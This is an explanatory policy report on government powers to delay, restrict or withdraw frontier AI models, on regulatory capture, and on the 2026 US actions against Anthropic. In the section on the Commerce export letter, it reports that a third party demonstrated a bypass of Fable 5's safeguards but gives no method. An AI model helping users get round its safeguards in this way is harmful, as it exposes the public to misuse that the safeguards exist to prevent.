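# Standing Government Powers to Intervene in Private Frontier AI Development, and the Risk of Their Capture

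## What standing, reserve and emergency powers are

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Governments have long held legal powers over private firms whose failures can hurt people outside the firm, such as banks, airlines and the operators of nuclear plants. Legislators are now deciding what powers governments should hold over frontier developers, including how strong those powers should be and whether officials may use them at any time, only when something has gone badly wrong, or never.

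A standing power is permanent legal authority that officials can use routinely, without declaring an emergency, as a tax inspector does when asking for a company's accounts. A reserve power is also permanent, but legislators intend it for rare use, when ordinary arrangements fail. For example, the Bank of England normally sets interest rates by itself, but Britain's Treasury can give it directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances. Officials can use an emergency power only after someone has found that a defined emergency exists, and the power normally expires.

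A legislature can write any of these three kinds of power into permanent law. An emergency statute may remain in force for decades, though its use is temporary. A reserve power with a demanding condition works much like an emergency power, except that nobody has to declare an emergency first and the power does not lapse automatically afterwards.

### Five respects in which powers differ

A power's terms matter more than its label. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) lists six questions that any constitution's emergency provisions have to settle: what conditions justify an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who exercises the powers, what those powers are, and who checks that the government uses them lawfully. These questions apply equally well to a statute about one industry, and they reduce to five ways powers over frontier developers can differ.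 The table shows the usual arrangement, but a legislature can combine features from different columns.

| | Standing power | Reserve power | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials of a regulator | A minister, sometimes with parliament's consent | A president, minister or cabinet, sometimes with parliament's consent |
| What triggers it | An ordinary legal test, or no test at all for mild steps | Failure of the normal arrangements | A finding that a defined emergency exists |
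| What officials may order | A wide range, mostly mild | A few strong directions | Strong restrictions |
| How long the order lasts | Until the regulator lifts it | For the period that the statute or the order sets | A short fixed period, unless someone extends it |
| Who reviews it | Courts or an appeal body | Parliament, and sometimes courts | Parliament and courts, often only afterwards |

Most constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency. A little over half of them require another body, most often a chamber of the legislature, to approve the declaration. Standing powers more often rest with an agency's career officials, who may know the industry better but are unelected.

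A trigger is the condition that officials must meet before they may use a power. It can be as loose as a concern about safety or as tight as a failed test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that even tight triggers rely on human judgement, which moves to whoever defines, measures and verifies the condition. Triggers also tend to widen. The typical constitution now names about two kinds of emergency, up from one in 1950.

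A trigger is different from the threshold that decides which companies a law covers. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, suggests covering any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would look at the company itself, such as its yearly spending on research and development. Crossing such a threshold makes a company subject to oversight but does not by itself give the regulator grounds to stop anything.

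The strongest safeguard on emergency powers is meant to be a limit on how long an order lasts. In republican Rome, a state of emergency expired automatically after six months. Bjørnskov and Voigt also describe a modern proposal by the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman, under which parliament must renew an emergency by an ever larger majority, so that in time a small minority can end it. For frontier AI, Rasser (2026) proposes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that an order lapse whenever the government misses a deadline for justifying it. Standing powers have no such time limit, though a legislature could put one on each order.

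A court, a tribunal or a parliamentary committee can review an order before or after it takes effect. Many scholars of emergencies think that speed matters most and that judges should wait, but a company that wins its case a year after losing its customers gains little from the ruling.

### What officials may order

From mildest to strongest, a law could let officials do the following:

- Demand information: the company hands over internal documents and test results, and its staff answer questions.
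- Test: officials, or outside experts whom they choose, examine a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards.
- Set conditions: the company may offer the model, but with a fix, closer logging or a narrower set of users.
- Delay release: the model stays off the market until a set date or until the company has dealt with a problem.
- Withdraw a model: the company takes a model away from people who already use it.
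- Halt training: the company stops building a model, or does not start.
- Take over management: the state, or an administrator whom it appoints, runs the company, as bank regulators can do with a failing bank.

A blocking order is a binding order to delay, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model. Most of the debate is about blocking orders, but a regulator that can issue them spends most of its time using milder powers, such as warnings. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest one. The milder powers still depend on the threat of a blocking order, because a company that is sure no order will follow has little reason to heed a warning.

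The ranking is also only approximate. Withdrawal can do more damage than a delay of the same length, because hospitals, banks or software firms may have built the model into their work. And an order that only delays release does not restrict a model the developer is already using internally. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on bank-style oversight, places the most serious future risks in companies' use of their most advanced models for their own AI research.

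### Supervision, licensing and enforcement afterwards

Quite different systems of regulation can produce the same order. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts these systems by whether they act before or after a harm. Prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible or happens too fast for any remedy to arrive in time. But it requires predicting the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses, and the resulting rules may cover far too much. Responding afterwards lets a government learn from real cases, but only once people have been harmed.

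Licensing, which some writers call approval regulation, bars a company from training or releasing a model without prior government approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three points at which a government could require approval: before training; before the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with the hardware run it; and before customers can use the model over the internet. Because the company has to show that its product is safe, it has a reason to disclose what it knows. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) counts this among the advantages of licensing, and proposes adding recall orders for cases where a developer tolerates more risk than the regulator does and profits from keeping an unsafe model in use.

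After-the-fact enforcement leaves the company free to act and makes it answer later, through fines, prosecution or lawsuits by people it has harmed. The prospect of these consequences also gives the company a motive to avoid causing harm, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein class liability as a mixture of prevention and response.

Supervision is continuous oversight by officials who can demand information and have discretion over what to require of a company. Wills treats both access to information and discretion as essential. Officials can ask for anything, so they must choose what to ask for. When they find a problem, they must also choose whether to advise the company quietly, demand a change, delay a product or go further. Supervisors usually start by asking how a company manages its risks, and examine the risks themselves only where the answers seem inadequate.

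If the regulator does nothing, a developer cannot release its model under licensing but can under supervision. The two can overlap, however. In Wills's scheme, the law would bar companies from certain activities, such as very large training runs, unless they had submitted to supervision, and officials could revoke a licence in extreme cases. This would in effect license the company, while most decisions about individual models would be settled through discussion between the company and officials. It would also give officials wide discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer article behind the proposal, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the aim is important enough to justify the risks of discretion.

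A supervisor has powers that an independent evaluator lacks. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. It can find a problem and perhaps publish it, but it cannot make the company act. Rosenbacke and colleagues name three things that bank supervisors have and such evaluators lack: pay that the company cannot cut off, a series of escalating steps known in advance, and a power to act as the last of those steps. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models before release under agreements with developers, so it is an evaluator in this sense even though it is a government body. Rasser wants Congress to create both an evaluator and an authority to act on its findings. Orders issued without an evaluator rest on unchecked claims, and an evaluator without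 legal authority behind it leaves the government to rely on laws made for other purposes, as when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Capture and political misuse

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions are steered away from the public's interests and towards those of the industry it regulates. Under the definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the steering must also be consistent or repeated and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Leniency caused by a staff shortage or an honest mistake is therefore not capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that observers of regulation diagnose capture far too readily, on evidence that only makes it plausible.

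*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* distinguishes two kinds of capture, neither of which requires bribes. In material capture, officials go easy on firms that may later hire them at much higher pay. In cultural capture, officials who spend their days with a company's staff come to see things as the staff do. Supervision is more vulnerable to both than fixed public rules are, because supervisors have wide discretion and use much of it in confidence.

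Political misuse is the use of a regulatory power by those in office to reward allies, punish critics or gain leverage. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, expects it from any agency that may decide which models are safe enough to release, and thinks the danger is especially high for AI because models produce speech. Some authors use "capture" broadly enough to include political misuse; Policy Exchange's *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* lists politics as one of several modes of capture. The two terms are worth keeping separate because the pressure comes from different people and tends to have different effects. A captured regulator is likely to be too lenient with the whole industry or its largest firms, while a politician who misuses a power tends to single out particular companies and may treat them very harshly.

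Protecting a regulator against political misuse can expose it more to industry capture, and vice versa. Suppose a legislature puts the regulator beyond ministers' reach, with a fixed term for its head and no duty to follow instructions. A president can then no longer order it to punish a critic, but elected politicians also cannot step in if it becomes too sympathetic to the companies, whose staff are now the people it hears from most. Under ministerial control, a minister can overrule a regulator that is too lenient, but can also use that authority to favour a friend. Funding involves the same trade-off. Rasser wants Congress to fund the agency so that it does not depend on industry fees, but politicians could then threaten to cut its budget.

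The trade-off is not exact. Industry also lobbies politicians, as Policy Exchange observes, so a minister's control may give companies another way to influence decisions. Gillian Metzger, reviewing work by the legal scholar Rachel Barkow for the online law journal Jotwell, reports Barkow's view that independent American agencies were often created out of fear of capture by industry, and that the usual protections, such as limits on a president's right to dismiss an agency's head, help but are often too weak to hold off well-financed interests. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) stresses that independence comes in degrees. It is more useful to ask how independent a regulator is, and from whom, than whether it is independent.

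### Why frontier AI raises the question

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts only three to six at the very edge of capability. With so few, a government could afford a team of specialists for each. But the small number also makes capture easier to imagine, because concentrated industries can lobby effectively and officials would deal with the same firms year after year.

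The technology also changes faster than legislatures usually work. For example, a rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them loses much of its value once developers find other ways to make models more capable, such as giving them longer to work on each question. This is a reason to leave officials some discretion, but equally a reason not to trust them to foresee much.

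The companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and learn what a new model can do before anyone else does. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the government as short of technical expertise. Officials may therefore act late if they wait for public signs of danger, and if they investigate earlier, they will depend on the companies to explain what they find.

### The three main positions

Supporters of standing powers, such as Wills, want officials to monitor frontier developers continuously and to be able to delay, change or stop a model without waiting for an emergency. Supporters of emergency powers would let the government restrict a model only after a written finding of serious danger, for a short time and subject to court review. Rasser proposes emergency orders of this kind but would also require a review of new models before release. Opponents of special powers would rely on general law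 and voluntary testing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) describes one such testing scheme, in which developers choose whether to give CAISI early access to a new model.

They disagree first about timing, because an emergency power is useful only if officials recognise the emergency in time for an order to change the outcome. They also disagree about whether a regulator in daily contact with a few rich companies would keep serving the public, and whether politicians who could stop a model would resist using that power against companies they dislike.

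## How the US government intervened in 2026 with laws not written for AI

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that lets federal officials delay or withdraw an AI model because it is dangerous. President Trump's administration nevertheless used procurement law in February and March, and export-control law in June, against Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models. Otherwise it relied on requests and voluntary agreements.

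### The supply-chain-risk designation

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next, and the two sides agree on most of that account.

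On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said the department would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for work unrelated to the military. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day.

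Procurement law lets the department exclude suppliers whose products could expose it to spying or sabotage. Hegseth had relied on two such statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the statute. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

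The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit heard the other case. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation while the case was pending, although Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the department. The majority's central finding was that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

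The courts drew different conclusions from Claude's unpredictability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two appeals judges who later formed the majority suggested at the May hearing that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, was reason enough to exclude Claude. The California judge pointed out that all such models are unpredictable. Only the distrust was specific to Anthropic, and the government had based it largely on the company's public statements.

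On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

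The designation did not block Anthropic from training models or selling them to customers with no defence work. The case is better evidence of political misuse than of a power to block development, since one court has found, on largely undisputed facts, that the government retaliated. It also shows how long court review can take, because the California ruling came six months after the penalties began.

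### The June executive order

In May the administration prepared its first formal process for reviewing frontier models before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing ceremony and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on a fear within the industry that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American developers and help China.

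Trump signed a revised version of the executive order on June 2. The draft had proposed that the government see models 90 days before release, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final text cut this to a month. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

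The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless expected the framework to become a standard that companies would feel obliged to meet, and expected any that stayed out to face informal pressure. The firm added that developers might not know in advance whether a model was covered, because the criteria are secret.

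The disclaimer also limits only what that one section authorises, and a later clause preserves every power agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of something similar on May 26, when the order seemed dead. They argued that without a settled process, the White House would have to improvise under heavy political pressure once a serious AI cyber threat arrived, and would probably overreach. They thought the draft order was about as mild as a federal intervention could be and wanted it signed despite its drawbacks, which included delays for participating developers and the chance that officials would favour particular companies as trusted partners.

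### How Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 had powerful cybersecurity abilities. Fable 5 was built on the same underlying model but intended for general use, with safeguards to keep users from reaching those abilities.

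The department had used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which works as follows:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a public list of more than 3,000 of them.
2. Adding an item to the list normally means publishing a rule, often after a period for public comment. If officials see an unacceptable risk that an export will serve a forbidden purpose, such as helping a hostile state's military intelligence, they can skip this and write to a single company.
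3. The letter informs the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once. The company must stop those exports or apply for a licence, which Commerce can refuse.
4. Commerce does not publish the letter. It may later issue a public rule for everyone.
5. The company remains bound until Commerce changes or withdraws the requirement.

Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* therefore describes the method as familiar but the order's breadth as unprecedented, because the order covered every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States.

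The fullest legal analysis is *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Commerce cited its authority to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models. According to Mayer Brown, the controls were new in three ways. Commerce treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier proposals had covered only its weights. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had suggested that it was not. And it imposed a worldwide restriction under a provision about specific countries, including China and Russia.

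The legal basis is weakest for remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nonetheless considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain-risk designation.

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out everyone

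Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationality of each user, including people in American offices who used Claude through their employer, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. It had no reliable way to do this and no time to build one, because the restriction had already taken effect. Within hours it withdrew both models worldwide but kept its older models available.

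A narrower order might have avoided the shutdown. According to Rozenshtein, Commerce could have controlled the weights, particular dangerous outputs, or all use of the models. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling those would have affected mainly the company's own foreign employees. The effect of controlling dangerous outputs would have depended on whether Anthropic's filters worked. By Anthropic's account of the letter, Commerce chose the broadest option and controlled all use.

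The order also denied access to Anthropic's own foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents. Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Unlike a delay of release, the order restricted internal use, but it did so by nationality, which has little to do with whether internal use is safe.

### What the government and Anthropic said about the danger

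The government did not publish its evidence. Its side comes mostly from Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. A company trusted by both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and on this account the letter was a reluctant last resort. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

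Parts of this case are strong. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports a concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. Anthropic itself had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for broad release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the company had written the government's legal argument itself and "called it a brand."

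Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), accepting that someone had found a bypass but describing it as narrow. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Before release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours to attack Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated them broadly. The company argued that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer, and that nobody could release a new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

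Both sides agreed that the safeguards had a weakness, but disagreed about how much it added to what an attacker could already do with other models. An independent evaluator could have answered that question by testing Fable against its competitors, and published at least the conclusion. Without such a test, outsiders had to rely on what officials and the company said.

They also disagreed about the motive for the order. Kahn reports that some observers saw it as further punishment for the dispute with the Department of War. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the department had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The known facts fit punishment, concern about a dangerous weakness, or a mixture of both.

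Anthropic had little formal protection. According to Sacks, it had an informal warning when it was asked to fix or withdraw the model, but the order took effect as soon as it arrived. The letter cited legal authority but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had received evidence only verbally. Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue, and it negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves mainly claims that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. A customer with employees in Canada did sue, arguing, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority, and the case was still pending at the end of June.

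### The lifting of the order and the delay of GPT-5.6

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and "trusted partners", including critical infrastructure operators, to use Mythos 5. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

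In return, MeriTalk reports, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more widely with the government. Lutnick explained that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). These terms are too general for another developer to work out how to avoid a similar letter.

On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider release in the coming weeks, while it and the government worked out "a repeatable process for future model releases". The request weakens the claim that the administration cared only about Anthropic's models. The administration still treated the two companies differently, since OpenAI received a request before its launch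 and Anthropic received an order after its own.

Many in the industry had feared that a voluntary scheme would become licensing in practice, and the events of June gave some support to that fear. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days. Two weeks after seeing Commerce act against Anthropic, OpenAI held back a product without any legal order. But the voluntary scheme itself produced neither result. Commerce had used export law against Anthropic, and the agencies were still designing the framework when OpenAI agreed to wait. Although the government did not make approval compulsory for every developer, it had shown that it could stop a model after release, which gave all developers a reason to consult the government before releasing one.

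### Great power without a standard

Rozenshtein's main objection to the June letter is that it was "standardless". The government can switch off a leading AI model by letter, on contested technical facts and amid personal hostility, without first saying how dangerous a model must be to justify this. The legal test, an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, does not specify how strong a model's safeguards must be. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to turn frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress must give it meaningful standards and a defined process.

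Anthropic largely agrees. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its June 12 statement, the company again supported a power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by statute, and it later circulated a draft bill in Congress.

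The pace of the technology partly excuses Commerce's lack of clarity, since no agreed measure existed for how hard a safeguard should be to defeat. But Commerce could still have been clearer under existing law, so some of the uncertainty came from its choices as well as from gaps in the statute. Mayer Brown points out that the department could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that all developers would know what concerned the government.

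The export power is closer to a standing power than an emergency power, since officials can use it without declaring an emergency and their orders have no fixed end date. The United States therefore already has something like a power to block frontier models, at least where the developer has foreign customers or staff. It is unknown whether a court would uphold such an order.

The episode shows that officials can act fast, since a widely used model became unavailable within hours of a letter. It is much weaker evidence on whether such action comes in time, because Fable was already in public use and nobody outside the dispute can tell whether the order prevented an attack. A single case, involving one administration and a company it was already in court with, also cannot show how often officials would use the power unwisely, or whether a regulator with clear standards and its own testers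 would have acted differently.

### The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

Well before 2026, lawyers had looked for existing laws that could be used to oversee AI. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, ranks the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising. It concludes that even together they could not support a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models, which would need new legislation.

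The Defense Production Act is most useful for obtaining information. Biden's order relied on it to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act also lets the president prioritize some contracts over others and allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could reserve AI chips for companies that met safety conditions, or tell other companies to work on something else first. This is unlikely, according to the memorandum. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic officials used the power to prioritize contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict anything.

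In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply more of its product, with fewer restrictions, which fits that history better than a safety order would. A president could therefore use the Act to remove a developer's safeguards as well as to demand information about them. Congress renews the Act only for limited periods, so it is a less permanent basis for intervention than export law.

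Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The Act could justify cutting off foreign users, but it fits poorly where the danger is an American company releasing a model to Americans. A developer could also argue in court that the Act's exemption for informational materials applies. Commerce restricted foreign access in June without any emergency declaration, so a president who wanted the same result would have little reason to use the Act.

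### The September accord and the requests that followed

After June the administration returned to making agreements with companies. On September 29 the White House announced an accord with six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the announcement to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The executive order in the title directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

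On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The Force and the companies set deadlines in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

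All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditors lack the independent pay and the power to act that bank supervisors have. The companies may still feel some pressure to comply, because one of the Force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum behind Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation, and because every signatory knows what the Commerce Department did in June.

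In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they believed posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5 they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. The June order's voluntary review is tied to the release of new models and does not cover research inside the companies, which was the subject of this request.

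## The case for continuous supervision with power to stop a model

Supporters of standing powers want officials to know what is happening inside frontier developers long before anyone has to write a letter like the Commerce Department's. Wills makes the fullest case for this, based on bank supervision. Under this scheme, officials could read a developer's internal documents, question staff at every level, sit in on meetings and examine products before release. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* lists other material officials would want, including logs of a model's outputs, records of its step-by-step reasoning, and versions that do not refuse dangerous requests, which testers use to measure what a model can do.

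Wills would start with light supervision, in which developers would send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results, and officials would ask for more when something worried them. At first, officials would mostly spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they later found serious risks, they could "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a model's release. They could also stagger releases so that institutions whose failure would endanger people had time to prepare.

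Without discretion, officials could only watch a disaster develop, even with full access to a company's information. Discretion also lets them match their response to the problem and reward candid companies with lighter supervision.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills supports supervision only where nothing else would work, supervision can achieve the aim, and the aim justifies the risks of discretion. Several features of frontier AI fit these conditions: it changes quickly, its failures could be very serious, and companies understand it better than governments do. Wills finds the same combination in aviation, nuclear power, and food and drug safety, where supervision is well established.

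Supervising AI differs in an important way from supervising banks or nuclear plants, because there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Bank supervisors have standard measures of how much a bank could lose, and nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats the lack of such a measure for AI as a reason for flexible oversight instead of fixed rules. It is also a reason for caution, because a company or a court will struggle to tell a supervisor's sound orders from bad ones.

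### The 2023 licensing proposal and what has changed

Much of the debate about licensing goes back to a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that such abilities spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, ways to enforce them, and registration and reporting by developers. In their summary, GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, they raised licensing cautiously, writing that the right system "may even include licensing requirements". In a post about the paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, a supporter of licensing warned that industry already had a prominent voice in the debate and a clear conflict of interest.

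The 2023 proposal addressed the danger expected from future models trained with much more computing power than before. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, and some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish safety information. But ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, says in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years.

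### The argument in five steps

The argument for standing powers, as Wills and other supporters make it, has five steps:

1. AI changes so fast that fixed rules soon go out of date.
2. Developers know much more than the government, and this will continue unless officials can demand information.
3. Officials who first study the technology during a crisis will judge badly.
4. Companies take a request more seriously when officials could issue an order instead.
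5. Governments will intervene in any case, and a published law is fairer than an improvised order.

### Do fixed rules go out of date?

California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. The 2024 bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that gained much of its ability by spending longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Caputo (2025) explains that the scale of training had appealed to regulators because they could track it through the resources it needed and because it roughly predicted a model's abilities. Both advantages shrink as developers rely more on other ways of improving models.

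A legislature could instead let officials update the rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can already change the thresholds in the AI Act without a new law, and suggests that CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating a computing threshold would be enough. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs, or a small model whose design came from a larger one. The threshold would also remain a poor guide to danger, however often they revised it.

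Updating a threshold changes which companies a law covers, but not what those companies must do. Giving supervisors discretion helps keep the requirements up to date. It also makes oversight harder to game, because a company cannot prepare for a question it does not expect. But wide discretion may not always be needed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close oversight and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. On that view, the speed of change justifies wide discretion now, and a legislature should plan to narrow it later.

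### Regulating companies or regulating models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the difficulty by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Spending is easier for non-specialists to follow than training methods, and a high threshold exempts start-ups.

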